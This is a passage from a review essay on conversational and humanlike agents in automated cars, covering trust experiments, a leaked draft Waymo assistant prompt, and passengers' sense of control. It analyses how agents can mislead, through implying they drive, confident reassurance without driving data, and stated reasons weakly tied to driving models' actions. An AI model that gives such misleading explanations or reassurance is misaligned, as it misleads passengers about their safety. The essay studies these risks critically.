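It is also hard to separate the effect of politeness from the effect of information. *Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles* reports two experiments in which drivers rated polite vehicles as more sociable and trustworthy, and found polite instructions more acceptable. But one of the politeness strategies was to give a reason for a request, which the information view also recommends. The results suggested that the best approach was to give reasons and thank drivers for their cooperation. Drivers may have valued the reasons for their content, even if they valued the thanks as courtesy.

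### What a fair test would hold constant

To isolate the effect of human likeness, a study would have to compare agents that differ only in a human cue, such as a name or the use of "we". Both agents would have to report the same events and give the same reasons, equally accurately and at the same moment. They would also have to use the same channel, so that the study doesn't compare voice with text, and answer the same questions equally well.

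To test the information view, an experiment would have to keep the agent humanlike but remove the reasons it gives. An experiment with four agents could vary both human likeness and reasons. It could show which affects trust more, and whether human likeness helps only when the agent has something useful to say.

The researchers would also have to check that people see the humanlike agent as more human, and ask separately about trust in the agent and trust in the driving. The Iris experiment and the Nottingham pod study met only part of this standard because they matched the information but not everything else.

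An agent's humanlike style can't be completely separated from the information it gives. "I am sorry for the sudden slow down" is polite, but it also implies that the car detected that it had braked abruptly. If a test removed every such implication, the humanlike agent might have little left to say.

### Phrasing and a robot body

Lee and colleagues gave 12 people three simulated rides of about six and a half minutes, each with a different agent: a voice with informational speech, a Nao humanoid robot about 57 centimetres tall with the same speech, and the same robot with conversational speech. Participants rated the conversational robot as more competent and much warmer than the other two agents. Its warmth score was 4.93 out of 7, compared with 3.25 for the informational robot and 3.08 for the voice. When the speech was informational, adding the robot's body made no significant difference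 to any rating.

The experiment did not include a trust questionnaire, and with only 12 participants it could easily have missed a real effect of the body. Five people ranked the conversational robot first and six ranked it last. Those who disliked it complained of distraction and too much information, so the extra content was noticeable.

A later experiment at the same university added the missing combination, a conversational voice without a body. Wang, Montavon and colleagues (2021) had 24 people experience fully automated driving with all four agents. According to a summary by Virginia Tech (2021), conversational speech and the robot body each made the agent warmer and more likeable, and neither effect depended on the other. One participant said "we" felt more natural coming from a robot in the next seat. Another found it boring to be alone in a car without driving, and liked having a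 physical object that interacted with them. These results fit the claim that people like an agent more when it is more humanlike.

In *Female Voice Agents in Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Dong, Lawson and colleagues had twenty students in a simulated level 5 car listen to the same conversational script in a male or a female synthetic voice, with or without the robot. The robot's presence made no significant difference on any of nine scales, but the gender of the voice did. Participants rated the female voice as more likeable and competent, and rated the male voice higher for perceived safety.

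Since the sentences were identical, information cannot explain these differences. The differences also give little support to the case for human likeness, because competence and safety should both be related to trust, but they moved in opposite directions. This experiment also had no trust questionnaire.

*Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* (2022) measured trust in 24 drivers supervising a simulated level 3 car. Each driver used agents with all four combinations of speech style and body. The takeover requests were the same for every agent, and most of the other messages differed mainly in phrasing.

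| Agent | Trust | Perceived accuracy of responses | Drivers who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational voice | 5.14 | 4.96 | 6 |
| Conversational voice | 5.00 | 4.82 | 11 |
| Informational robot | 5.36 | 5.28 | 1 |
| Conversational robot | 5.21 | 5.17 | 6 |

Conversational phrasing did not significantly change trust, though average trust scores were slightly lower with it. The robot body raised trust by about 0.2 points, which was only just statistically significant. The conversational voice was the clear favourite but had the lowest average trust score. The informational robot had the highest, yet only one driver ranked it first. Drivers who disliked the robots described them as distracting or uncomfortable.

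The robot's body had an effect even though the robot told drivers nothing that the voice did not, which counts against the view that only information matters. Still, the effect was small, and the researchers used the Jian questionnaire, in which "the system" could mean the robot as easily as the driving. The finding about phrasing is also weakened because half the messages were takeover requests with identical wording, so drivers heard little difference between the two styles.

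A physical body may not always help an agent gain trust. Chakravarthi Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which greater human likeness raised trust in a virtual agent but lowered it in a physical robot.

### A map, a gesture or a face

An interface can also inform passengers without words. Chakravarthi Kumaran and colleagues describe a video experiment by Häuslschmid and colleagues that compared an animated chauffeur with a miniature of the car and its surroundings as ways of showing that the car was responding to objects around it. Only the miniature increased trust compared with a display of the car's indicators alone.

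The information view predicts this result. However, the miniature shows the whole scene, which probably tells people more than a chauffeur's reactions do. It may have done better because it gave more information, as humanlike agents may have in other experiments. The comparison also doesn't show whether a chauffeur would add anything if shown alongside the miniature.

Chakravarthi Kumaran and colleagues tested a small abstract robot that moved but did not speak. They put fake sensors on the roof of a parked Hyundai, presented the car as self-driving, and invited 40 people to sit in it and decide whether to go for a ride. For half of them, the robot turned and nodded in greeting, faced the road and looked from side to side, then turned back and nodded again. The others sat with a motionless object on the dashboard. People who met the moving robot scored significantly higher on two trust questionnaires.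 Thirteen of those 20 described the experience as safe without being asked about safety, while nobody in the other group did.

The robot's greeting is a social cue, and many participants said the robot made them feel less alone. But the robot also looks from side to side, which suggests that the car is monitoring the road. Participants gave this as a reason for feeling safe, and one said, "It was checking what was happening around".

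A pilot study also suggests that the meaning of the robot's movements mattered. When the robot moved at random, people took it for an anxious driver who wasn't paying attention, so lively company is not reassuring in itself. Testing a robot that greeted passengers but never looked at the road would help separate the effect of company from that of information. In this experiment, the gestures only appeared to show what the car was detecting, because an assistant triggered them and the car could not drive itself.

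*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Intelligent User Interfaces* (Ruijten, Terken and Chandramouli, 2018) found that people trusted a conversational interface more than a graphical one, with averages of 4.46 and 3.70. They also rated it as more intelligent, humanlike and likeable. Waytz and colleagues would expect this pattern, but people receive information differently in a conversation than from a display, so the result can't show whether human likeness or the form of the information increased trust.

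*AVID* (Aremyr and Jönsson, 2017), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, came closer to a fair test and used a real car. Aremyr and Jönsson drove people around a 400-metre course in a Volvo, with a blind hiding the human driver so that the car could pass for level 4. On each of three laps, the car stopped for a pedestrian and steered around a traffic cone. One part of the screen always showed nearby objects and what the car was about to do. Another part gave messages as text and icons on one lap, through a cartoon face called Kim with a computer-generated voice on another, and through a video of a man called Isak on another.

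Ten people answered all the questions. Their average trust was 5.12 out of 7 with text, 4.66 with Kim and 5.06 with Isak, and none of the differences was significant. People perceived Isak as much more humanlike than the text (0.73 compared with 0.41, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1) but did not trust the car more with Isak. Kim, the cartoon, scored only 0.32, below the text, so it did not work as a humanlike agent. Its voice also annoyed people.

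An experiment with ten people can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation, so human likeness could still have a moderate effect like the one Waytz and colleagues reported. But the result suggests why a humanlike agent might add little in a well-designed car. Passengers could already see on the screen that the car had noticed the pedestrian, and Isak gave them no further information. Aremyr and Jönsson concluded that human likeness affects people's acceptance of automated cars indirectly, through how useful and easy to use the interface seems.

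### Free conversation and two kinds of trust

*ChatGPT on the Road* controlled what the agents said more closely than most experiments. Its 40 drivers heard the same voice from both agents, and after each hazard a hidden operator played the same sympathetic line for either one. Drivers could talk freely only with the ChatGPT agent. This raised affective trust but did not significantly raise cognitive trust.

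This is mixed evidence for the information view. Both agents made the same remarks about the hazards, and drivers found them about equally credible, which fits the view. But the ChatGPT agent also gave drivers more information, because it could answer questions. The researchers counted 63 remarks and questions about traffic, navigation and the driving situation, and 98 general questions on anything from the weather to linear programming. Drivers rated this agent as significantly more competent. If information builds trust, their cognitive trust should arguably have risen too.

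Human likeness doesn't easily explain the results either. Drivers did not rate the ChatGPT agent as significantly more humanlike, warm or likeable than the scripted one, although they found it more lifelike. They may have felt closer to it simply because it replied to them.

Everyone in the experiment drove manually (SAE level 0), so the experiment did not measure trust in a self-driving car. Drivers who asked about a speed limit or a honking car still made every driving decision themselves. In a driverless taxi, the important questions are about the car's decisions, and good answers to those might affect cognitive trust more.

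### When the agent should speak

If information increases trust, passengers should trust an agent that announces every event more than one that often stays quiet. Hamid and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 41 people riding as passengers in a level 4 car. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task on a phone or watched a video on the phone.

One version of the agent spoke immediately about each of six events. The selective version spoke immediately only about an emergency vehicle. It waited 20 seconds before reporting a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and it did not mention a pedestrian crossing, a work zone or a mild slowdown. Both versions used the same recording for any event they both reported.

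Passengers found the selective agent much less disruptive, with an average interruption rating of 2.14 out of 7 compared with 3.71. They also found it less useful, at 3.71 compared with 4.51. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.96 and 4.95, even though the selective agent left out half the messages. This counts against the idea that more information always produces more trust, but the estimate is not very precise, and the true difference in trust could be nearly half a point in either direction.

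The trust question after each event was about the agent's decision to speak, wait or stay silent, so it did not directly measure trust in the driving. After each set of rides, passengers also answered three broader questions about confidence, reliability and trustworthiness. The selective agent averaged 5.08 and the talkative one 4.66, which was again not a significant difference.

People who already trusted automated vehicles tended to trust the selective agent more than the talkative one, while people who started with little trust tended to do the reverse, a difference that the averages obscure. Earlier trust correlated strongly (0.72) with trusting the selective agent more. One participant objected that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Another did not need narration of things that were obvious through the windscreen.

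Information therefore seems to matter most to passengers who doubt that the car has noticed what they can see. Several participants said a short acknowledgement would be enough, with details later or not at all. All the participants were between 19 and 30, so older passengers may want something different.

### Whether human cues help the information get through

These experiments are better evidence that human cues increase liking for the agent than that the cues have no other effect. Someone who accepts that information is what earns trust can still favour a humanlike agent. An explanation is useful only if the passenger notices, understands and believes it, and a natural voice or social phrasing may help with all three. If so, human likeness would make the information more effective, and an experiment that treats the two as alternatives would miss that effect.

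Some evidence suggests that human cues make information more believable. In the level 3 experiment, drivers thought the robot responded more accurately than the voice alone, although both gave the same correct information. *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect outside cars. People who had to pass an automated industrial vehicle in a narrow corridor reported more trust when a humanlike robot sat on top and pretended to drive.

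*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites several studies that link human likeness to trust in robots. In one, people trusted a robot more when its introduction emphasised humanlike rather than machinelike qualities. In another, greater human likeness raised trust by making the robot seem more intelligent, much as Waytz and colleagues proposed for cars.

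Estimating how large the effect usually is requires a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments, including those that found no effect. A list of positive findings can't provide that estimate. Even a reliable average for robots might not apply to cars, because people usually judge a robot by its own actions, whereas an agent in a car may be describing what a separate driving system does.

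The evidence on understanding is more mixed. In the level 3 experiment, the researchers paused each drive twice and asked multiple-choice questions about what was happening on the road, what it meant and what would happen next. Drivers scored higher with the robot than with the voice alone, which favors human likeness. But they scored lower with conversational than with informational speech, even though those who preferred the conversational voice often called it explanatory. The researchers suggest that drivers were comfortable with the conversational agents and relied on them for information instead of watching the road closely.

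Drivers responded to takeover requests equally quickly with every agent, but they generally handled the car more smoothly afterwards if the agent had been conversational. The researchers suspect that the terse style irritated people and made them drive more aggressively. If so, conversational phrasing improved their driving by improving their mood, without helping them take in more information.

There is therefore a stronger case that human cues make passengers believe the agent's explanations than that they help passengers understand them. Greater belief helps only when the agent is right about the car, as it was throughout these simulations. A humanlike voice or body would probably make a mistaken explanation more convincing too.

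## The case for caution when the agent that talks is not the system that drives

In most experiments, researchers planned both the agent's lines and the events on the road, but an agent in a real car may have no access to information about why the car acted. Hardin argues in a position paper that this separation between the agent and the driving system puts people at risk, because designers often make the agent look and sound like the car itself. People will naturally ask the agent why the car swerved, whether or not it has that information.

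Hardin calls this an inherent deception. That is too strong for an agent that openly describes its limits, but it fits many of the lines researchers have written for humanlike agents. For example, "We are slowing down because of road construction" implies that the speaker took part in the decision or at least knows the reason for it, which is misleading if the agent has no connection to the driving system.

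Such an agent also can't tell how confident the driving system was. A car may brake because it has almost certainly detected a child, or because it can't rule out that a shadow is one, and the two stops look the same from outside. Hardin expects this problem to last because what engineers can read out of a driving system depends on its design, and designs keep changing.

### "Why did we brake?"

Suppose a car brakes sharply beside a parked van. A pedestrian is standing on the pavement, but the driving system braked for a cyclist who was about to come out from behind the van but stopped. The passenger, who didn't see the cyclist, asks, "Why did we brake?" Hardin distinguishes three degrees of connection between the talking agent and the driving system, and the truthful answer is different for each.

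When the connection is weakest, the agent only observes what the car does. If it has a camera, it can register the sudden stop and the pedestrian. The obvious reply, that the car braked for the pedestrian, is plausible but wrong. The agent can truthfully say that the car slowed suddenly, that someone is standing nearby, and that it can't tell whether the car slowed because of that person. Hardin's example of a system that explains driving from the outside is LINGO-1, made by the British self-driving company Wayve. LINGO-1 has no humanlike form.

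With a closer connection, the driving system gives the agent some explanation, such as an attention map, which highlights the parts of a camera image that a neural network weighted most heavily. If the map highlights the edge of the van, the agent can say that the driving system was responding to something there. To mention a cyclist, the agent would also need a list of the objects the system had detected. Even then, its wording could mislead the passenger. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a paraphrase can change how certain a statement sounds, so "possible cyclist" in the car's data might reach the passenger as "there was a cyclist". According to Hardin, developers have demonstrated this kind of link for written and spoken explanations but not yet for a humanlike agent.

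The talking agent is most closely connected to the driving system when it is part of the driving model. It could then say "I braked" without misrepresenting who was driving, but it is less clear whether it could also give the true reason. Some recent driving systems are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both a written reason and a planned path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four of these models by changing the written reasons and measuring how far the planned path moved. For instance, if a model had written that it would stop for a pedestrian, they could replace this with a statement that the road was clear. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the movement produced by a paraphrase with the same meaning.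 The remaining effect was small compared with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason from the camera images, then ran the model again to see whether the reason and the path changed together. Overall, they concluded that the stated reasons were only weakly connected to the driving. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) had found something similar in models that its researchers trained. Removing the written reasoning barely affected the planning, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made the planning much worse.

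A weak connection between the written reason and the driving doesn't necessarily make a car less safe. A car that ignores a false sentence and stops for a visible pedestrian is driving well. The written reason may also be correct without having caused the braking, if the model derives both from the same view of a cyclist. But an agent that reads out such a reason is commenting on the braking much as an outside observer would.

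That commentary can also be wrong. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, 10 of them built for driving, could identify which things in a street scene affect the car. For example, a green light may be why the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. Most questions had only two possible answers, yet the best model answered just 70.6% correctly and four models did worse than chance. Models that answered more accurately did not plan more accurate paths for altered scenes, but with so few models, the comparison could have detected only a strong relationship.

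The driving models also scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models that shared their language component. A separate assistant might therefore interpret a street better than the driving model does, but have less information about the driving model's decision. An agent built into one of today's driving models can truthfully say that the model gave a cyclist as its reason for braking, but it can't guarantee that the cyclist was the cause. That uncertainty is awkward to explain to a passenger just after the car has braked hard.

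Connecting the agent more closely to the driving system creates a new danger if information can flow in both directions. Hardin imagines a passenger complaining that the car drives too carefully, and the agent treating this as a reason to cut off other traffic. Feng cites evidence that passengers can rate an agent favourably even while trying to get round its refusal to speed, so a pleasant conversation doesn't show that the passenger's request was safe. A one-way link, in which the driving system sends information to the agent but accepts none from it, would avoid this risk and still let the agent give passengers accurate information.

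### Authority, dependence and betrayal

The most immediate harm Hardin describes is misplaced authority, in which people mistake the agent's guess for the car's own account. If the agent wrongly says that the car slowed for roadworks, a supervising driver may stop looking for the cyclist it actually slowed for. A robotaxi passenger can't take over, but may stay in a faulty car because the agent gives an innocent explanation, or abandon a working one because the explanation is alarming.

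The agent might acquire this authority without discussing the driving. Feng notes that a conversational agent can offer navigation advice, explain hazards and help with control through one interface, which makes the boundaries between these functions harder to notice. Someone who has had good advice from a voice for weeks may come to rely more on the car's driving as well. Feng treats this as a possibility to investigate rather than an established effect. If it does happen, a good conversation after a failure might also restore people's acceptance of the car before anyone has fixed the driving.

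Hardin gives less detail about dependence, but seems concerned that people who feel close to an agent will rely on it too heavily, including when it is wrong. The extreme case Hardin mentions is "AI psychosis", the delusional experiences that clinicians have linked to long involvement with chatbots. This seems unlikely to result from a twenty-minute taxi ride and a little more plausible for a car owner who talks to the same named companion every day, although Hardin offers no case involving a car.

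Betrayal is one of the worst outcomes in Hardin's argument. Hardin compares the agent to a person who claims responsibility for work that someone else did. Among people, discovering such a pretence destroys trust, and serious betrayals can cause lasting moral distress. A passenger who has treated the agent as the driver might feel the same on learning that it had no part in the driving.

This remains a conjecture. Hardin's paper makes an argument and proposes an experiment, but reports no data. Researchers have not established whether passengers discover that the agent talking to them is not the system driving the car, and nobody has yet measured whether they feel betrayed when they do. Many people already know that chatbots make things up, and Hardin asks whether they will be as tolerant of an agent in a car or will find its mistakes unacceptable because safety is involved.

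The reaction probably depends on what the passenger wanted from the agent. A passenger who only asked for music has lost nothing. But a frightened passenger has a real grievance if they asked whether the car had detected a lorry and the agent confidently said yes without access to that information. Hardin wants safety engineers to analyse such cases with the methods they already use for technical hazards, which would mean specifying how each harm arises and how severe it is. That would help, because "betrayal" could mean anything from mild irritation to never riding in a driverless car again.

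### Giving the driving system its own agent

If people confuse the two systems, a designer could give each its own agent. Torggler, Edwards and Wintersberger (2022) tested this in *Beyond the Halo*, using one conversational agent for the driving system and another for entertainment. A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one thing improves people's opinion of another, as when a charming entertainment agent makes the driving seem better. Separate agents might prevent this by making it clear which system deserves the credit, but the researchers found no significant difference in trust between using two agents and using one.

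Hardin infers that separation alone is unlikely to work. *Team at Your Service* (Wintersberger, 2023), a later article based on the same research, suggests another explanation. Participants supervised a level 2 car while reading and talking with the agents. Their trust ratings, monitoring of the road and driving did not support the idea that separate agents improve calibration. But the participants already distinguished well between the car's subsystems and based their trust mainly on how they perceived the driving automation, so there was little confusion for a second agent to clear up.

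The experiment therefore casts as much doubt on whether the problem exists as on whether the remedy works. These drivers judged the car by its driving, as a careful person should, but it would be rash to assume that everyone does. Earlier studies suggested that drivers have trouble telling subsystems apart, and the agents in this experiment were only voices, with no face or body to suggest that they were the car. A robotaxi passenger looking at a phone also has less evidence about the driving than someone supervising it.

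Separation is meant to make trust more accurate, and a difference in average trust would not have shown whether it does. Two groups can trust a car equally on average even if only one of them notices when the driving gets worse. Feng suggests varying the quality of an agent's advice independently of the quality of the driving. If people delegated more of the driving after only the advice had improved, they would be transferring trust from the advice to the driving. Comparing single and separate agents in such an experiment could then show whether separation reduces the transfer.

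In *Embodied Conversational Agent Teams for Trust Calibration in Automated Vehicles*, Premstaller, Kotsios and Wintersberger (2023) used comic strips of everyday scenes in an automated car to compare single embodied agents with two kinds of team, one organised like a company and the other like a spaceship crew. The results suggested that the company team could help calibrate trust, while the spaceship crew did not. Perhaps more people are familiar with the roles in a company. Because the study used comic strips, its findings may not apply to people relying on an agent in traffic.

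Splitting the agent also doesn't give the agent that represents the driving any more information. If it can't obtain the driving system's reasons, its title may just make its guesses sound more expert.

### Waymo's "helpful passenger"

Waymo uses one agent and has it say that it isn't doing the driving. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, which introduced the assistant in July 2026, describes Gemini as "like a helpful passenger". A rider can ask it to request a pullover, but it otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route. The Ojai van became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026).

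Hardin makes almost the same comparison, but as a warning. Gemini has no live driving data, so it has less information about the drive than a human passenger, who can at least look out of the window. Its connection to the car is weaker than even the weakest degree Hardin describes, in which the agent observes how the car behaves.

An early system prompt for Waymo's Gemini assistant shows how the company planned to handle riders' questions about the driving. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer gives a language model before any user speaks to it. The researcher Jane Manchun Wong found this one in the code of Waymo's app in December 2025, according to Gülen's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (2025). It has more than 1,200 lines, and Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* quotes much of it.

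Waymo had not released the assistant at the time, and a spokesperson said features its team was testing might never reach riders. Under the draft rules, the assistant had to tell riders who wanted to pull over to use a button, but the released version can make the request itself. Other rules may have changed too, so the prompt is evidence of Waymo's thinking in late 2025 rather than of what Gemini tells riders now.

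The draft prompt required the assistant to keep its identity distinct from the Waymo Driver and never attribute driving or perception to itself. If a rider asked how it saw the road, it was supposed to reply that the Waymo Driver uses lidar, cameras and radar. The prompt lists a reply beginning "I use a combination of sensors" as a mistake. If the assistant couldn't find an answer, it had to say so and not invent one. These rules would prevent the most obvious kind of misrepresentation that worries Hardin, and riders are more likely to notice the distinction in ordinary conversation than in a company's blog post.

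The rules on incidents are harder to defend on grounds of honesty. The assistant must never explain, confirm, deny or speculate about the car's actions during the ride, and the same ban covers accidents, videos and news reports involving Waymo. It should say it can't analyse specific events, then immediately make a general statement about safety, without sounding defensive or apologetic. Complaints about a ride go to the feedback channel in the app.

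The agent is right to refuse to explain the ride in progress, because it has no driving data and could only guess. That reason doesn't apply to a crash in the news. The same prompt lets the assistant answer general questions, such as who won the last World Series, so it could presumably summarise a published report about a collision. The ban legitimately protects the company from unreliable statements by its assistant, but a rider may mistake the refusal for a technical limit. Two of the four approved replies don't mention a limit at all. A rider who asks what happened in a video of a Waymo hitting something may hear only that safety is the Waymo Driver's top priority.

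The assistant responds more warmly to compliments than to criticism. If a rider praises the smooth ride, the sample reply expresses delight and adds that the Waymo Driver is designed for a smooth and safe journey. An assistant that welcomes praise for the driving but won't discuss criticism of it gives riders a one-sided picture, even if everything it says is true.

### Reassurance from an agent that can't see the road

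The prompt has separate instructions for nervousness and criticism. When a rider asks "Is this safe?" or says "That seems close", the assistant should acknowledge the feeling and then make a short, confident statement about safety. In the sample reply, it assures the rider that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and is designed to keep a safe distance from everything it sees.

The assistant's reply that the system "sees all around the vehicle" may accurately describe the system in general, but the rider was asking about something in particular, perhaps a lorry. The assistant would give the same reply whether the driving system had been tracking the lorry for ten seconds or had missed it completely, so the reply is no evidence that the system has detected it. The rider could easily feel safer anyway, without good reason, because the present tense makes the reply sound like a report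 on what is happening now.

Having separate rules for worried riders and critical ones makes the problem worse. A rider who complains about the car's driving may learn that the assistant can't analyse specific moments, but the rule for anxious riders doesn't require the assistant to say so. Frightened riders are therefore the least likely to hear about this limit, even though they are the most likely to rely on the assistant's answer.

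Waymo has a reasonable case for offering riders some reassurance. Fear makes a ride unpleasant, and a robotaxi passenger doesn't need to stay alert. If the car is very safe, a general reminder of this could bring a nervous rider's trust closer to the level its safety justifies. Cabin crew calm people during turbulence without looking at the weather radar, and few passengers feel deceived. The same words would be much more dangerous in a level 2 car, where a worried driver should look at the road. Even in a robotaxi, a confident reply might discourage a rider from ending the trip or contacting support when needed.

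Honesty about a car's errors may also worry passengers less than companies fear. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared vague explanations with specific ones, which were more likely to expose errors in what the car had perceived. Errors without consequences had no significant effect on passengers, and the specific explanations tended, if anything, to make them feel safer. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) varied how many perception errors the car made and found that passengers generally felt less safe when a car with many errors gave detailed explanations. If detail mainly worries people when the car is making many mistakes, it helps them match their trust to the car's reliability.

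The earlier of these studies also cites evidence that placebo explanations, which contain no real reason, can have the same positive effects as genuine ones. So even if Gemini's reassurance made riders calmer, that would not prove the reassurance was justified. Both studies concern explanations of what the car perceived, so they don't show how riders would react to an agent that says it doesn't have that information.

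An honest reply can still help the rider. According to the prompt, the in-car screen could show a three-dimensional view of what the car perceived, along with a button for pulling over. The assistant could acknowledge the fear, say that it can't check the road itself, and direct the rider to the view and the button. A rider worried about a lorry could then look for it on the screen. Researchers could compare this reply with the scripted reassurance by giving riders one or the other in a simulator, on some rides where the car has detected the lorry and on others where it has missed it. The better reply would leave riders calm when the car has detected the lorry and make them more likely to ask the car to stop when it hasn't.

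## Whether a talking agent gives passengers control or only a feeling of it

Suppose a passenger in a driverless car says, "Please slow down." If the car slows down, the passenger has real control over the ride. The agent might instead explain that the car is already below the speed limit and will turn off at the next junction, which informs the passenger but doesn't change the ride. Or the agent might reply, "Of course, leave it with me," without being able to pass the request on, and the passenger could feel in control even though the request had no effect.

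Questionnaires on perceived control measure only how much control passengers feel they have, which can be less or more than they actually have. A passenger who hasn't noticed the button for pulling over, for example, has more control than they feel. On an uneventful ride, an unfounded feeling of control may do no harm and may make the journey more pleasant. It becomes dangerous when something goes wrong and the passenger tells the agent instead of pressing the button.

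### Why conversation could raise or lower the feeling

A passenger can ask a talking agent what is happening, object to it and get an answer. The answer makes the next few minutes easier to predict, and predictable events feel more controllable. Being heard may matter too. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people who imagined riding in fully automated cars wanted a part in the higher-level decisions about the journey, and did not describe control as driving by hand. Conversation suits that kind of control well, but only if the passenger's answers can change decisions such as which bridge to take.

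A humanlike agent could also reduce passengers' sense of control, because it may seem like another person taking over. *Driving With Agents* cites research in which a humanlike helper in a computer game reduced players' sense of autonomy and their enjoyment. In smart homes, however, human likeness eased people's feeling of losing control, which the researchers attribute to a wish for connectedness at home. The results may also differ because players want to play the game themselves, while few people care about operating a thermostat themselves.

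### A figure on the dashboard

*Driving With Agents* tested whether an agent's form changes how much control drivers feel they have. Its 116 participants, recruited on a university campus and about 23 years old on average, drove roughly four kilometres in a simulator. While driving, they asked the agent to find music, change the navigation and send a message to a friend. A hidden experimenter controlled the agent's replies. Each driver had one of four agents, which were either a head or a full figure and either appeared on a tablet or were physical objects. All four agents had the same voice and facial expressions.

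| Agent | Perceived control | Cognitive trust | Affective trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on a screen | 5.52 | 6.10 | 5.79 |
| Physical head | 5.89 | 6.31 | 6.19 |
| Full figure on a screen | 6.13 | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Physical full figure | 5.50 | 5.90 | 5.74 |

A fuller body and a physical form made a significant difference only when combined. Drivers with the physical full figure felt less in control than drivers with the same figure on a screen (p = .011) and had less cognitive trust in the system (p = .020). The difference in affective trust fell just short of significance (p = .063). For the heads, the physical version scored higher on all three measures, though not significantly. Drivers kept to their lane equally well with every agent.

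The four agents carried out the same requests, so drivers had the same actual control with each. The 0.63-point gap between the two full figures is therefore only a difference in how much control drivers felt they had. It is about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a change in an agent's form, although even the lowest average was well above the middle of the scale.

In a mediation analysis, perceived control appeared to account for about half of the gap in trust for the full figures: 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.44) of the 0.48-point gap in cognitive trust. However, drivers rated control and trust in the same sitting, so cause and effect are uncertain, as in the Iris experiment. Drivers irritated by the figure may also have rated the system lower on everything.

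According to the researchers, a physical full figure seems like another person who intends to take over the driving. They did not ask drivers whether it seemed that way, and one of their results fits the explanation poorly. In a preliminary test, 40 people rated how strongly the agents reminded them of a human. The full figure on a screen scored 5.82 and its physical version only 5.18. If resemblance to a person threatened drivers' sense of control, the screen version should have threatened it more. The physical figure was also only 11 centimetres tall, so it was unlikely to seem like a rival for control. Its physical presence may have affected drivers for some reason other than its resemblance to a person, or they may just have found it a nuisance.

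A fuller figure increased cognitive trust among drivers who knew little about in-car information systems, but had no significant effect among knowledgeable drivers. Because of how the researchers coded their analysis, the increase strictly applies only to agents on a screen. First-time robotaxi riders may be more like the inexperienced drivers, which is a reason not to assume that a humanlike agent would lower their trust.

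### Why drivers and passengers might react differently

Passengers in the Nottingham pod study felt more in control of their journey with a conversational agent than with voice commands or a touchscreen. Their role could explain why they reacted differently from the drivers in the simulator. An agent that seems to have a will of its own can only compete with a driver for control of the car, but a pod passenger has no wheel or pedals, so having someone to talk to is an improvement. *Driving With Agents* similarly suggests that a prominent agent may help convince people that a self-driving car is capable, while a person who is driving may prefer an agent that remains an assistant.

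The two studies may not conflict, though, because they made different comparisons. The pod study compared conversation with other ways of giving instructions. In the simulator, everyone had a conversational agent and only its form varied, so the experiment could not show whether talking with an agent lowers a driver's sense of control. Conversation could increase a person's feeling of control even if a figure on the dashboard reduces it somewhat.

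The pod passengers and the drivers also answered different questions. The passengers reported their control over the journey, while the drivers rated two statements about the information system, one of which was that the "usage procedure is completely up to me". Feeling in control of a music search is different from feeling in control of a car. To find out whether being a driver or a passenger matters, researchers would have to give both groups the same agents and ask them the same questions about the ride.

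Supervising drivers' reactions are harder to predict because they are responsible for the car but are not steering it. They might welcome an agent's company, as a passenger would, or resent its interference, as a driver would.

### Trusting the car and still wanting the wheel

In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) recruited 206 licensed drivers online, aged 20 to 73, and had them imagine themselves in the driver's seat of an automated car. The participants saw pictures of two journeys from that seat. On a busy motorway, another car cut in at an unsafe distance. On an empty suburban street, their car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. Half the participants saw a minimal display, and half saw everything the car was processing.

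Each journey had three scenes. After each scene, participants chose what they would do, from letting the car continue while they checked their phone to taking over the driving. The researchers converted these choices into the highest SAE level, from 0 to 3, that each participant would accept. Participants also picked statements about whether they trusted the car, which the researchers converted into a trust score from −2 to 4.

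People who trusted the car more also accepted more automation (a correlation of 0.58). But trust left about two thirds of the variation in accepted automation unexplained, so many people wanted more or less control than their trust would suggest. People with more negative attitudes to automated vehicles trusted the car less (−0.58) and accepted less automation, though this second link was weaker (−0.37). Neither trust nor accepted automation was significantly related to how error-prone or risk-taking people were as drivers.

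Trust was fairly stable across the two journeys, with a correlation of 0.58 between them. The correlation for the amount of automation people accepted was almost zero (−0.002). Someone who accepted a lot of automation on the motorway was no more likely than anyone else to do so near the school. Tanevska and colleagues conclude that the amount of automation people accept depends heavily on the situation. But if the school had simply made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the people who accepted the most automation on the motorway would still have accepted the most in the suburb, and the correlation would have stayed high. Either different situations worried different people, or the choices were a poor measure of how much control people wanted.

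Fourteen participants explained their answers. One wrote, "I feel safe, but i prefer to take over". Another thought the car was behaving correctly but would have been happier with the option to take over. These two people's wish for control was not a sign of distrust, and a more reassuring agent might not have satisfied it. Others worried mainly about what nearby drivers would do, which an agent can't change.

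These are preliminary results from imagined journeys in a car without a talking agent. Tanevska and colleagues also report that the amount of information on the display influenced trust, but they give no figures. The answers still suggest that some people want an actual means of intervening, which an agent that only talks would not provide.

### What people can change by voice

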